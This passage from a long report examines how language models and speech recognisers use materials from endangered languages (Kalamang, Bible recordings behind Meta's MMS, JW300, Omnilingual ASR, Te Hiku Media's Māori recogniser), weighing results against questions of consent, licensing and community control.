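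The examples take up less than a fifth of the book but account for most of the gain. Adding the explanations made no difference to translation into English. It raised scores for translation into Kalamang by about three points, which Aycock and colleagues attribute to vocabulary. The explanations mention Kalamang words that also occur in the test, and in the researchers' analysis, the share of the test's words that appeared in a prompt predicted that prompt's score well. The grammatical rules could still have made a small contribution, since the same prompts could have supplied both words and rules.

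Later experiments also found little benefit from the grammar. GPT-4.1 scored 56.7 with sentence pairs and 58.2 with the grammar added, a difference well within the margin of error. In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* (2026), Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues trained a small model to use such materials, then repeated the training several times, each time omitting one kind from both the training and test prompts. For translation into Kalamang, the score fell by 8.4 points without the dictionary, 7.3 without the sentences and 1.5 without the grammar passages. Hus and Anastasopoulos had earlier found the same for most of the 16 languages they tested. According to *Speaking of Language* (2026), a review of such research, their translations into English from languages including Kalamang were nevertheless "almost usable" with a dictionary and the full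 grammar. Most of this evidence comes from small or older models, and a stronger one might benefit more from the explanations.

Grammatical knowledge did help with other tasks. Gemini glossed Kalamang sentences best when given the examples plus a long list of general features of Kalamang and English, such as word order. It got 46.1% of the labels right this way, compared with 40.1% when given the whole book. Aycock and colleagues argue that a glossing tool would help linguists and speakers more directly than a translation tool would.

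These results bear on who should decide how the book is used. Visser wrote the explanations and the book is published under Visser's name, but the example sentences, the most valuable part for a translation system, come from Kalamang speakers.

### After the model has answered

A model can use a grammar in its prompt without any change to its weights, so if the next user asks for Kalamang without supplying the book, the model is no better at it than before. Training changes the weights, so whatever the model gains from the material stays in it, including in any copies the developer distributes.

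Šnajdr and colleagues found both effects in one small model, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. They trained one version on correct translations from four varieties of Romansh, a language of Switzerland, with dictionary entries and other help in each prompt. That version scored 60 with the help and 46 without it, while the original model scored 21.5 without help, so much of what the trained version had learned about Romansh was in its weights.

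They trained another version by reinforcement learning, in which the program rewards the model's better translations, and left Kalamang out of the training data only because they needed it for the test. The data did include sentences from the grammars of seven other small languages, among them Ulwa in Papua New Guinea and Gyeli in Cameroon. This version scored 34.6 into Kalamang with materials in the prompt. Without them it scored 16.9, close to the untrained model's 14.7, because it had learned to use a dictionary but had not learned Kalamang.

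This difference gives whoever holds an unpublished grammar some control. They can allow its use in prompts for one project and refuse it for the next, which is why archives tend to prefer uses that leave the material under their control. But the company running the model may store the prompt and, if its terms allow, train a later model on it. PARADISEC addresses this risk by letting users upload recordings only to services that agree not to keep them. Users can also save the translations and train another model on them. And if the grammar is on the open web, as Visser's is, nobody can stop others from pasting it into a prompt.

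Developers may also prefer training if it gives better results, but whether it does varies by language. Ravikumar, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *A Factorial Study of Synthetic Data Generation for Low-Resource Machine Translation*, turned three grammars into training data for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their software extracted 761 sentence pairs, 2,558 dictionary entries and 399 rules from Visser's book. Gemini then swapped words in the sentences and adjusted the endings according to the rules, which produced thousands of new Kalamang sentences. After training, Gemini's translations into English scored 14.7 on average and 21.5 in the best case. Putting relevant sections of the grammar into the prompt gave 27.8. For Tuatschin, a Romansh dialect, training gave the best result, 31.7, compared with 23.5 for prompting. A rule allowing prompts but not training would therefore have lowered translation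 quality considerably for Tuatschin but not for Kalamang.

Another technique falls between prompting and training. When a model processes a prompt, it stores intermediate results for every token and reuses them as it writes. For a long book, these results take up a lot of memory. A "cartridge" is a much smaller substitute. A program has the model write questions and answers about the book, then adjusts the cartridge, but not the model's weights, until the model answers with it much as it would with the book itself. *Cartridges++* (Laguna, Monteiro and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apple, used the Kalamang materials as one of four tests of the method. It found that cartridges can interfere with answers to unrelated questions, and suggests switching them off for those questions.

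A Kalamang cartridge would be a separate file, so its owner could delete it and the model would lose what it had gained from the book, which is impossible for material absorbed into weights. But anyone with a copy could use the file without the book, so once copies circulated, the file would be almost as hard to recall as the book itself. An archive that allows prompting but forbids training would need to state which rule applies to such files.

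Prompting is a weaker substitute for training when the material is recordings. In *Multimodal In-context Learning for ASR of Low-resource Languages*, Li and Niehues (2026) put recordings and their transcripts in three endangered languages, Khinalug, Kichwa and Mboshi, into prompts for models that accept sound. With more examples, the models generally assigned a higher probability to the correct transcript of a new recording, but prompting alone still produced poor transcripts. In their best system, a second model chose among candidate transcripts from a Meta speech model that they had trained further on two to four hours of each language. On this evidence, a community that wanted a speech recogniser but no training on its recordings would get very little.

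### Whether the book has already been used in training

The benchmark only works if the model has not already learned Kalamang. In its report on Gemini, Google overstated how little Kalamang is online, reasoning that a language with fewer than 200 speakers has virtually no presence on the web, so the model "must rely on the data given in context". Aycock and colleagues count more than 3,000 Kalamang sentences with translations, a dictionary of similar size and the grammar book, all available to researchers online. They also released their own copy of the data, with the book divided into examples and explanations. Protecting the test sentences would not keep the rest of the book out of a company's training data.

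Recent models show no sign of having learned Kalamang from the grammar. Ravikumar and colleagues asked several to translate 500 sentences taken from it, with no materials in the prompt. GPT-5.2 scored 12.0, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each scored 11.3, about what a model gets for fluent guesses. These scores are weak evidence that the book was absent from the models' training data, because a model could have seen the whole grammar in pre-training and still scored this low. When the same team deliberately trained Gemini on the real sentence pairs from the book, its score rose only to 12.7.

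Shaw and colleagues had a better safeguard for Kanuri. Nobody had digitised the 1981 grammar before they scanned it and corrected the text by hand, so they could be nearly certain that no model had trained on it. This safeguard works only once for each book, and only if the scan stays off the web.

### How far the agreement reaches

According to *True Zero-shot MT*, Tanzer and colleagues got the Kalamang-speaking community's permission to use its data, and Visser, the linguist who had worked with the speakers, was a co-author. The compilers of the UCLA and Fieldwork datasets report doing much less. Tanzer's team was not legally required to ask, because Visser had published the grammar under CC BY 4.0, which requires only credit.

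Later teams have used the material without a similar agreement of their own. Aycock and colleagues acknowledge this and say they rely on "the assumption of continued consent of the Kalamang community", as Tanzer's team had discussed it, but in Pine's guide "continued" consent means asking again. Šnajdr and colleagues chose their grammars partly for their CC BY licence. They thank two Romansh organisations for dictionary data, but used the licence as the criterion for the small languages in their study.

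Aycock and colleagues' assumption is reasonable for their own experiment. A benchmark is made for others to run, so a community that agreed to one presumably expected further tests of the same kind, including Google's test of Gemini. The agreement applies less clearly to training a model on Kalamang, because what the model learns of the language stays in its weights, or to generating thousands of artificial sentences that could end up on the web alongside real ones. It would be hard to argue that the agreement covers a commercial translator. Some communities do not want machine translation of their language at all, and agreeing to a research test does not settle whether Kalamang speakers want it.

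Asking the speakers again for consent would be easier here than in most cases, because there are about 130 of them in two villages, and Visser knows them and still works in the region. But Aycock and colleagues considered it infeasible to find proficient Kalamang speakers to judge their translations, and a team that cannot reach speakers for that cannot easily ask for their consent. It would have helped to publish the first agreement with the benchmark and to state whether it covered only prompts or also training, and whom to contact about any other use.

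The researchers got a well-known test, and Google got an impressive demonstration of its new model. The phone app and the children's book came from Visser's own work and needed no language model. The app translates into Indonesian, while the experiments all tested translation between Kalamang and English.

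## Bible recordings in over 1,000 languages: Meta's speech models

Over four years, Visser's project recorded and transcribed more than fifteen hours of Kalamang. A recorded New Testament averages about thirty-four hours, and almost every word of it already exists as text. Missionary organisations have made such recordings in well over a thousand languages, many of which have hardly any other transcribed speech. In May 2023, Meta released speech models trained on these recordings.

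*Scaling Speech Technology to 1,000+ Languages* (Pratap, Tjandra and colleagues, 2023) describes the Massively Multilingual Speech (MMS) project. Its models transcribe speech in 1,107 languages and read text aloud in the same number. Other leading recognisers covered about 100 languages at the time. Another MMS model identifies which of 4,017 languages a person is speaking.

The New Testament readings came from goto.bible, bible.com (the site of the Bible app YouVersion) and a website belonging to Faith Comes By Hearing, a non-profit organisation in Albuquerque, New Mexico. The organisation offers audio scripture in more than 2,000 languages and aims to reach every language that has a translation by 2033, according to its YouVersion profile, *Faith Comes By Hearing*. Meta's team collected 1,626 recordings in 1,362 languages, totalling 55,000 hours, and found matching text for 1,130 of the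 languages. Nearly every recording has a single reader, usually a man.

### From chapters to verses

The websites had one audio file per chapter, 6.7 minutes long on average and sometimes as long as 43. The team cut these into verses, which last about 12 seconds.

Meta's researchers used forced alignment, as the VoxAngeles team did for single words. They first trained a model on 8,000 hours of existing transcribed speech in 127 languages. The model divides a chapter into slices of a fiftieth of a second and estimates how likely each letter is in each slice. A program then looks for the most probable way to spread the known text over the recording, keeping the letters in order. Suppose the text is "no" and the recording lasts three slices. The model gives *n* probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1 in the three slices, and *o* probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. If *n* takes two slices, the probabilities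 multiply to 0.32. If it takes one, they multiply to 0.49, so the program puts the boundary after the first slice. A 43-minute chapter has 129,000 slices, so the team had to write a faster version of the program to process it.

Most of the 1,130 languages were not among the 127 the model was trained on, and many use different alphabets, so the team converted all the text into the letters a to z. The Hindi for "how are you", for example, becomes *aap kaise haim*. A model that has learned roughly what an *m* sounds like in 127 languages can usually find one in a language it wasn't trained on.

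The recordings did not always match the text. Many readers began by announcing the chapter and the version, and they spoke number words where the text had numerals. The team put a wildcard at the start of each chapter and in place of every numeral. The program could match a wildcard to any speech that did not fit the rest of the text.

Some alignments were still wrong, so the researchers scored each verse:

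score = (log P(verse) − log P(free)) / T

P(verse) is the probability of the best path that spells out the verse, P(free) is the probability of the letters the model would have chosen without seeing the text, and T is the length of the audio. The score is 0 if the model would have chosen the same letters without seeing the text. A very negative score suggests that the reader said something else. The team trained a second alignment model on the verses that scored above −0.2 and used it to realign everything.

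A few readers had paraphrased the text or added their own interpretations. To catch these passages, the researchers trained a speech recogniser on half of each recording and used it to transcribe the other half. They discarded clips in which it got more than 10% of the characters wrong, about 1.7% of the total, and dropped some recordings altogether. This makes sense for training, but it also removes some of the few places where a reader spoke freely instead of reading.

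The resulting dataset had 44,700 hours of recordings in 1,107 languages, an average of about 40 hours per language. In most languages, the team used the Gospel of Mark for tuning, the Gospel of John for testing, and the other books for training. CMU Wilderness, an earlier project at Carnegie Mellon University, had built synthetic voices in 699 languages from similar sources, but its method discarded far more audio. It would have kept 11.1 of 26.5 hours of Telugu recordings, while Meta's method kept 26.2.

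### Sermons and songs without transcripts

For thousands of languages, the team had only audio recordings. Global Recordings Network, a missionary organisation, publishes Bible stories, evangelistic messages, scripture readings and songs in more than 6,000 languages and dialects, labelled by language but without transcripts. Meta's software removed music and silence and cut the remaining speech into clips of up to 30 seconds. After the team dropped languages with less than five minutes of training material, 7,700 hours in 3,809 languages remained.

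Meta used these recordings to train its language identification model. In a test on clips from 102 languages, the model chose the right language 97.2% of the time, even though it had 4,017 to choose from. A phone service could use such a model, since it has to know which language a caller is speaking before it can transcribe the call. Pratap and colleagues point out that much work on mining speech from the web also depends on language identification, so a few minutes of a recorded sermon can help a company find more training data in the same language.

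Meta pre-trained the MMS models on 491,000 hours of speech. Three-quarters of it came from the European Parliament, in only 23 languages. The New Testament readings made up 11% of the hours but covered nearly all of the 1,406 languages in the data.

### Results against Whisper

Pratap and colleagues compared MMS with Whisper, OpenAI's recogniser, on 54 languages that both covered. In the test recordings, people read sentences from Wikipedia, so training on scripture gave neither system an advantage.

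| System | Languages | Hours of transcribed training speech | Average word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 | 99 | 680,000 | 44.3% |
| MMS, smaller version | 61 | 3,000 | 19.1% |
| MMS, full version | 1,107 | 45,000 | 18.7% |

On average, MMS made less than half as many errors as Whisper after training on a fifteenth as much transcribed speech. But it did better on only 31 of the 54 languages, so much of the gain must come from languages that Whisper handled very badly. The full version needed a small set of extra weights for each language, called an adapter, to distinguish between languages. Without adapters, its error rate was 24.8%.

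For the other thousand or so languages, Meta had no such independent test. The recogniser got at most 5% of characters wrong in 1,059 of the 1,107 languages, but it was tested on the gospel of John, usually read by the same person as the training data. That is much easier than transcribing an elder's story or a conversation between neighbours. For 18 languages with other data, Meta could compare scripture with other training material. Recognisers trained on ten hours of New Testament readings got 12.2% of characters wrong, compared with 9.3% for those trained on ten hours from Common Voice, a collection of volunteer recordings. The Bible recordings are worse training data but still useful, and for most of these languages there was nothing else on that scale.

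### The readers' voices

For text-to-speech, Meta trained a separate model for each language on a single recording, to avoid mixing voices. Software removed any background music. The team also dropped the 15% of clips with the most varied pitch, which often had several people playing different characters. In most languages, the result is a synthetic voice modelled on one reader. Anyone can download the model and have it read any text, including things the reader would never have said.

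The researchers asked listeners to rate samples in 61 languages from 1 to 5. The synthetic voices averaged 3.51 and the human readers 3.61. Except for English, the listeners did not have to know the language, so the scores measure only how natural the speech sounded. To check the words, the researchers transcribed the synthetic speech with a recogniser trained on the same readings, which got no more than 5% of characters wrong in 945 languages. A fluent speaker might notice mistakes that neither test can detect, such as a wrong tone or a stress that changes the meaning.

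Because each synthetic voice has its own model, Meta could delete the voice for one language without retraining the others. It could also remove that language's adapter from the recogniser, though the recordings would still have some influence on the shared weights. Neither step would affect copies that people have already downloaded.

### Asking Christian ethicists

Pratap and colleagues wrote two paragraphs on the ethics of training on religious texts. They consulted Christian ethicists and concluded that most Christians would not regard the New Testament or its translations as too sacred for machine learning. They contrasted this with the Quran, which they said was originally not meant to be translated. They added that many earlier researchers had used the New Testament for machine learning.

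Meta's researchers also checked whether their recognisers wrongly inserted religious language. They counted a word as religious if it was at least twice as common in the New Testament data as on the web. Such words appeared only 0.7 percentage points more often in the recognisers' output than in the output of a model trained on Wikipedia readings. The Persian recogniser wrote "Jesus" or "spirit" four times where the comparison model never did. The researchers acknowledge that the method is crude (in English it counted "you" and "they" as religious), but it gives no sign of a serious bias.

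The ethicists' answer about the text is believable. Missionary organisations exist to spread it, and the New Testament is in hundreds of languages because Christians wanted it translated. But Christian ethicists cannot answer for the people who recorded the readings or the communities whose languages were recorded. A reader might be content for strangers to analyse the words but object to a machine that speaks in the reader's voice. A community might welcome the New Testament and still want to decide who builds software in its language.

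Hutchinson (2024) makes a similar complaint in *Modeling the Sacred*, a position paper on religious texts in language technology. Meta's team identified religious words automatically because it could not find speakers of most of the languages it covered. Hutchinson points out that without speakers, the team also could not discover other concerns that communities might have. Hutchinson, a researcher at Google, nevertheless credits Meta for discussing the question, which few papers do. Of the 88 papers mentioning the Bible that Hutchinson examined, 48% concerned an Indigenous language.

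Missionaries often translated scripture to replace local religions. The Kenyan human rights scholar Makau Mutua uses the term cultural genocide for what happened to Indigenous cultures when they met missionary faiths. Hutchinson thinks the term is right in some cases and perhaps too strong in others, because many communities combined Christianity with their own beliefs, and some have used Bible translations to keep their languages alive. People may therefore value a recorded New Testament as one of the best records of their language, resent it, or both, and an outsider cannot guess which.

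According to Hutchinson, Bible recordings in Kanien'kéha, or Mohawk, remain subject to the community's practices concerning speakers who have died. People can follow these practices only if they know who the speaker was and that the speaker has died, and anyone who downloads a synthetic voice for one of 1,107 languages is unlikely to know either.

### Four languages in Canada

Pine, the First Peoples' Cultural Council and the Endangered Languages Project criticize MMS in a guide last revised in June 2026. They write that Meta built text-to-speech systems for four Indigenous languages of Canada from data it had scraped from Faith Comes By Hearing, apparently violating the publisher's terms, and released the models without the knowledge or permission of the speakers whose voices it had used. They also report that communities fear that AI will be used to impersonate their members, especially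 those who have died.

The guide's claim about consultation goes further than the evidence in Meta's 2023 paper. One of the guide's questions to technology companies states that Pratap and colleagues "reported" consulting no Indigenous communities or speakers before they built and released the voices. The main text of the 2023 paper has no such statement. The guide cites a later journal version and a "Section 2.3", but judging by the guide's links, that section appears to belong to a different article. The 2023 paper does report consulting ethicists and asking native speakers, of Mongolian and Persian for example, whether certain words were religious. It does not mention asking any reader or community for permission.

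Pine and the two organisations are probably still right about what happened. Meta's researchers describe consulting ethicists, so they would very likely have mentioned talks with four First Nations or other Indigenous communities, and they say they could not find speakers of most languages. The claim that the readers did not know is harder to check, since the guide does not describe any contact with them. It is a reasonable inference, because the readers had dealt with a Bible publisher and nothing in Meta's paper suggests that anybody wrote to them.

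### What the publisher allows

The guide links to Faith Comes By Hearing's general website terms. The organisation's separate *API License Agreement* (2021) covers software developers who want to fetch its material automatically. Developers must describe the intended use and obtain a key, which the organisation can refuse or cancel. Listeners may use the recordings only for personal, non-commercial purposes, and other uses need further consent. The agreement allows offline copies only of items that the organisation marks for download. Developers must give access free of charge and in a way that "brings glory to God".

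Copying tens of thousands of hours to train a company's models does not fit these conditions. But the agreement binds only developers who use that service, and Pratap and colleagues do not say whether they used it. If they downloaded files from the public website, other terms applied, and the law may permit some copying regardless of a website's terms. "Apparent violation" is therefore a fair description.

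The agreement protects Faith Comes By Hearing, the owners of the translations, and the religious purpose of the recordings, but even complying with it fully would not have involved the speakers. If Meta had asked and the organisation had agreed, the people who read for the recordings would have been no better informed. A community that wanted to use the recordings to build a speech recogniser for its own radio station or school would also need the publisher's consent, and its plans would have to conform to the publisher's statement of faith.

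*OpenBibleTTS* (Guzmán, Beyene and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem by using only openly licensed recordings. It collected 3,469 hours of Bible readings in 37 languages from the Open Bible platform, whose licence lets anyone reuse them with credit and under the same terms. The team labelled the readers in each language so that developers can keep their voices apart. The most intelligible synthetic voices came from EveryVoice, a toolkit that Pine and others developed for languages with little data, although listeners in most languages preferred Google's commercial system. Using only open licences limited the project to 37 languages, compared with Meta's 1,107. The licence also gives only the publisher's permission, and readers who agreed to the free distribution of scripture may not have expected their recordings to be used to make synthetic voices.

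### Ten questions for companies

Pine and the two organisations end their guide with ten questions that communities can put to technology companies. Several concern the start of a project: what the company intends, how it obtains free, prior and informed consent, where its data came from, and whether it consults communities while building a model. Others cover how it applies the OCAP and CARE principles, whether its relationships with communities outlast the project, and what its record is on Indigenous languages. The rest deal with release: whether qualified speakers test a model, who weighs the risks, how the company responds to objections, and how it shares the benefits.

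One question in the guide is how a company verifies that the speakers it works with "have the mandate and authority" to share information that belongs to their community. By that standard, a signed form from each reader would not have been enough for MMS. The guide also recommends that communities own the data and models outright, and that companies release neither openly without clear consent from a community's language authority.

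A company working in a thousand languages could not answer all these questions with one policy. Answering them one language at a time is more practical, because a community only needs answers about its own. For a particular language, Meta could say which recordings it used, who read them and where they came from. It would need to keep the publisher's catalogue information with the audio, and training pipelines tend to lose that information.

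### A parallel corpus from *Watchtower*

Researchers who build translation systems have also relied on religious publishers. They need parallel corpora, which are collections of texts with translations matched sentence by sentence. In 2019, researchers released one called JW300, with about 100,000 sentences in each of 300 languages, taken from the website of the Jehovah's Witnesses, a Christian denomination. Most of the sentences came from the denomination's magazines, *Awake!* and *Watchtower*, according to Hutchinson. By March 2024, other researchers had cited the corpus more than 180 times.

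One group that depended on JW300 was Masakhane, a network of researchers in Africa who develop technology for African languages. The dataset was freely available on OPUS, a site for parallel texts, and Masakhane's members used it to quickly build translation systems for languages with almost no other data. In 2023 the Centre for Intellectual Property and Information Technology (CIPIT) at Strathmore University in Nairobi checked the legal position for them. The case study *Masakhane* reports that the Jehovah's Witnesses' copyright notice explicitly prohibited text and data mining. Masakhane asked for permission, and the Jehovah's Witnesses refused.

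Masakhane then stopped using the corpus and turned to text that communities produce themselves, according to CIPIT's *"AI for Good" Case 1*. Like Meta, it had been using a publisher's material in a way the terms prohibited, but it asked for permission and accepted the refusal, even though this set back its own work considerably. The refusal protected the publisher's interests, not those of speakers of the 300 languages, some of whom were in Masakhane and wanted the translation systems.

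The episode shows that a corpus's presence on a reputable site does not guarantee that anyone has cleared the rights, though researchers who find it there are likely to assume so. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), in a study that draws on Masakhane's work, observes that resharing data helps collaboration but complicates questions of privacy, copyright, ownership and commercial use. Masakhane's decision also did not take the magazines out of circulation. Hutchinson recounts that a 2023 check of an early version of MADLAD-400, a huge collection of web text, covered 498 languages and found significant amounts of Jehovah's Witnesses text in 37 of them and of Bible text in 141. A developer who has never heard of JW300 can therefore still train on the same articles.

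CIPIT concludes that researchers need broader exceptions to copyright. Such exceptions would have let Masakhane continue. Unless they treated volunteer networks and large companies differently, they would also make it easier for large companies to train on Bible recordings without asking the publisher.

### Paid speakers and an internal collection

Meta took a different approach to consent for at least some of the data for its next large recogniser. *Omnilingual ASR* (Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues, 2025) presents the system, which Meta released in November 2025. It covers more than 1,600 languages, over 500 of which no recogniser had covered before.

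For several hundred languages, Meta commissioned new recordings. Local organisations recruited and paid native speakers, aiming for ten people per language, each speaking for an hour. The speakers chose from more than 1,500 questions, such as whether it is better to have a few close friends or many acquaintances, and could skip any they disliked. Meta asked them not to give personal details. By the time of training, it had 3,350 hours in 348 languages, an average of nearly ten hours per language.

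This is spontaneous speech from people who knew they were recording for a company, which makes it better material than scripture and fairer to the speakers. Many people spoke a language fluently but did not write it confidently, so typists sometimes worked from handwritten notes. When the team had other speakers check samples in 206 languages, they found the wrong language label in 20.

Partners supplied more recordings. Meta gave money or other support to African Next Voices, to a fund through which new language communities joined Common Voice, and to a project for 11 African languages. These programmes recorded volunteers or paid speakers who took part to help build speech technology.

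The commissioned recordings were nonetheless less than 3% of the transcribed speech, whether measured against the 120,710 hours that Keren and colleagues give as the total or the 177,700 hours that their listed sources add up to. More than three-quarters of the listed hours fall into a category that combines partner, licensed and internal data and covers about 1,100 languages. It includes "an internal dataset of publicly available speech recordings", and Keren and colleagues also mention internal collections that Meta had developed for earlier recognisers. The New Testament readings behind MMS are very probably in this category, since they fit that description and cover a similar number of languages.

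Even less is known about the speech used for pre-training. Meta used 4.3 million hours, including 460,000 hours whose language it had not identified. All the transcribed data would account for less than 5% of the 4.3 million. Keren and colleagues describe the main addition only as a large internal collection of unlabelled speech, and do not say where it came from, who is speaking or what the speakers agreed to.

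The commissioned recordings do quite well on the guide's questions about payment and the source of the data. They do less well on authority, because ten paid people can consent to the use of their own voices but not on behalf of everyone who speaks the language. Meta also released the recordings and models openly, which the guide advises against without a community authority's consent. The sources of the internal collection are not public.

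### Does leaving a language out do harm?

Keren and colleagues write that researchers often avoid small languages, partly because of the cost and partly for fear of exploiting the speakers. They defend their project by arguing that this caution is harmful. Without speech recognition, they write, no one can search recorded folktales and political speeches, and speakers have no dictation, subtitles or voice-based help for people with disabilities. Young people move to languages that do have these tools, and their own language declines faster. Keren and colleagues call leaving a language unsupported "itself a decision" and argue that the right response to ethical worries is to work with communities.

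Much of this is true. An archive with sixty hours of untranscribed stories is hard to use, and even a poor first draft can save a transcriber time, as Liu and colleagues argued for their invented communities. The claim about young people is weaker. Parents and schools surely affect the choice of language far more than subtitles do, and a recogniser built after children have stopped speaking the language will not make them start again. Pine and the two organisations add that exaggerated promises about AI can draw money and attention away from the community-led work that keeps a language in use, a harm that Meta's argument leaves out.

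The benefit also depends on the system's accuracy. In the 546 languages with less than ten hours of transcribed training speech, Omnilingual ASR got an average of 18% of characters wrong, and its error rate was below 10% in only 195. It was below 10% in 841 of the 881 languages with ten to fifty hours, but for many of these the data is probably a New Testament reading, so the test is again mostly one person reading scripture. In one experiment, a single model got 2.9% of characters wrong on the Bible recordings and 20.3% on the commissioned speech. The two tests cover different languages and the commissioned ones had less training data, which explains some of the gap. Still, the folktales in an archive sound much more like the commissioned speech than like the Bible recordings.

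The strongest support for Meta's position is that one version of its new model can transcribe a language it does not cover if a user gives it a few recordings with transcripts as examples. On 32 languages that the team left out of training, its character error rate with ten examples was 14.4%, compared with 26.3% for the best model without examples. Half of those languages were widely recorded ones, such as German, so results for small languages may be worse. But because the models are open to download, a community with the right computer can run them itself without sending Meta any recordings, an option that a policy of leaving small languages alone would not have produced.

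This argument does not justify MMS, however. It assumes that the only choice is between building a recogniser and abandoning the speakers, but Meta could also ask people to record and pay them, as it did for its own commissioned recordings. Ten hours each in 348 languages is a manageable expense for a company of Meta's size. The argument also doesn't justify synthetic voices, since nobody needs a copy of a particular reader's voice to search an archive or dictate a message. And when a community has considered a tool and declined it, a company does not neglect the speakers by leaving their language out.

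When choosing which languages to commission recordings in, Keren and colleagues gave lower priority to those that earlier recognisers already covered, naming MMS as an example. This was a sensible way to reach new languages, but it meant that the communities whose New Testament recordings Meta had used without asking were among the least likely to be offered paid work on the next system.

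## Māori speech in OpenAI's Whisper and in Te Hiku Media's own recogniser

When OpenAI released its speech recogniser Whisper in September 2022, Māori, the Indigenous language of New Zealand, was one of the 99 languages it covered. Te Hiku Media, a tribal radio station in Kaitaia, in the country's far north, had already built a Māori recogniser from its own recordings and from phrases that volunteers read aloud. Whisper can therefore be compared with a recogniser that Māori speakers built for themselves, a comparison that isn't possible for most of the languages in Meta's Bible collection.

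### From cassettes to an online archive

After decades of repression, only one in four Māori spoke the language by 1960, according to *How AI is helping revitalise indigenous languages*, an article by the UN telecommunications agency ITU. Māori became an official language in 1987, and iwi (tribes) set up radio stations to broadcast it. Te Hiku began in December 1990 and belongs collectively to five iwi of the Far North: Ngāti Kuri, Te Aupōuri, Ngāi Takoto, Te Rarawa and Ngāti Kahu.

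*He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (2022), Te Hiku's history of its own work, describes how the archive grew. On one early programme, Cissy Midtgard interviewed elders from around the region on varied topics, because the main purpose was to let listeners hear how the elders spoke. Staff also took tape recorders to community meetings and the openings of ancestral houses.

In May 2013 the station met with elders and other native speakers at Mahimaru Marae, a local meeting place. They passed resolutions to nurture the Māori spoken in the region and to use new technology to keep it alive, according to Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak*. The elders wanted the stories online, where relatives who had moved away could hear them. About 84% of the members of the five iwi live outside the Far North.

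Te Hiku decided against using YouTube because Google's terms gave the company the right to make derivative works from uploads, which Te Hiku thought might include training models to sell. It built its own platform instead, later called Whare Kōrero ("house of speech"). Lee reports in *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, on the chipmaker Nvidia's blog, that the platform holds about 1,000 hours of speech from native speakers, some born in the late nineteenth century. ITU reports 3,500 hours of partly labelled audio from native speakers, but it may count the material differently.

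The elders who spoke on the radio in the 1990s agreed to a broadcast, and many have since died. Te Hiku's history does not mention asking each speaker or family about training a model. The 2013 meeting is the closest thing to consent for the archive. The compilers of the UCLA datasets had no comparable decision by elders of the community the recordings came from. But the elders at the meeting were deciding about putting stories online, several years before the speech recogniser was built.

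### Ten days of reading aloud

In 2017 Te Hiku began transcribing interviews with elders and tagging phrases specific to the region. The work was too slow for staff to get through the archive by hand. The following year Te Hiku won a grant for Kōrero Māori, a project to teach computers the language.

Te Hiku lacked the transcribed speech it needed to train a recogniser to transcribe the archive, so it wrote text first and asked people to read it aloud. Staff explained the project to elders, asked for their support and invited them to the station to read phrases. The recordings were good, but there were not enough of them, and a recogniser also has to work for children, middle-aged people and learners.

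Te Hiku invited the public to record Māori phrases. In ten days, more than 2,500 people signed up and read over 200,000 phrases, producing more than 300 hours of speech, or about seven minutes per person. This method gives a recogniser far more voices to learn from than Meta's later target of ten paid speakers per language, but seven minutes of each voice is too little to make a good synthetic one.

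Te Hiku trained its models on eight Nvidia processors without having to send the recordings elsewhere. Leoni, Steven and colleagues (2024), who all work at Te Hiku, describe how the recogniser developed in *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies*. The first version used DeepSpeech, open-source software from Mozilla that processes a recording in order and keeps a memory of what came before. The current version uses a design called Conformer, which also compares distant parts of the recording directly. The training data grew from about 400 hours to 5,000, and the word error rate fell from 27% to 10%. The paper does not break the 5,000 hours down by source.

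### A better score and a broken dialect

Two or three language specialists read each new model's transcripts, while three or four engineers study the error rates. The two groups then meet to decide whether to release the model.

One version tended to lose text when a second person started speaking in an interview, and resumed only when the first speaker returned. To test for this, the specialists compiled an hour of radio news in which a presenter introduced clips from two interviews. The engineers then made extra training examples by joining clips of different speakers end to end. The new model handled changes of speaker better and had a lower word error rate.

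But the new model no longer spelled the local dialect reliably. In most of New Zealand, speakers pronounce *wh* roughly as *f*. Native speakers in the north often say *h*, so *whakarongo* ("listen") sounds like *hakarongo*, but the spelling stays the same. Earlier models had learned to keep the *wh*, but the new one sometimes wrote *whakamua* ("forward") as *haka mua*, two real words that make no sense together. The WER formula counts that as two errors, a substitution and an insertion. There were too few of these errors to outweigh the improvement elsewhere.

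The model also confused *ko* and *kua*, two small words that can begin a sentence. The team decided that this fault need not delay a release, because either word gave a grammatical sentence, but it did delay the release over the dialect fault. Leoni and colleagues write that "WER decrease is not more important than the language community". A developer that looked only at the average score would have released the model, which would have served the five iwi worse than the previous version.

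The team suspected that 930 hours of English, added to help with bilingual speech, had made the model worse at recognising northern Māori. In English words like "happy", the sound *h* is always written with the letter *h*, which may have weakened what the model had learned about the dialect. The team then added about 90 hours from Kōrero Māori, with speakers from all over the country, and more than 500 hours of artificial recordings that switch between Māori and English. The model recognised the dialect again, and its word error rate fell further. Nobody tested the effects of the English and the remedies separately, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

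### What the 92% measures

Te Hiku's best-known figure is 92% accuracy for Māori, with 82% for speech that mixes Māori and English. Lee reports both without saying what recordings they come from, and Nvidia has an interest in the result because Te Hiku used its chips and software. Accuracy in speech recognition usually means 100% minus the WER, so 92% would be a WER of 8%, close to the 10% that Leoni and colleagues measured on sentences Te Hiku had selected and transcribed for the purpose.

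Scoop (2024) later applied the number to tools that transcribe Māori, give feedback on pronunciation and turn text into speech, although no single measurement could cover all three. The reasonable reading of the number is that the recogniser gets about nine words in ten right on the kind of speech Te Hiku collects.

Te Hiku's recogniser may do worse on old tapes from elsewhere. The Archive of Māori and Pacific Sound began exploring this with Te Hiku in 2024, according to the University of Auckland's *Putting te reo artificial intelligence to the test* (2024). A media release from RNZ, the public radio broadcaster, lists conditions for using Te Hiku's tools on recordings that count as taonga, or treasures. Nobody may rebroadcast or reuse the recordings except as agreed, and a review will check how well the tools handle dialects and names that people no longer use.

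### Terms of guardianship

A *kaitiaki* is a guardian or caretaker, and *kaitiakitanga* is guardianship, with duties towards ancestors as well as descendants. In its 2022 history, Te Hiku says that it looks after the recordings but does not own them, and that any benefit from them should go back to the people they came from.

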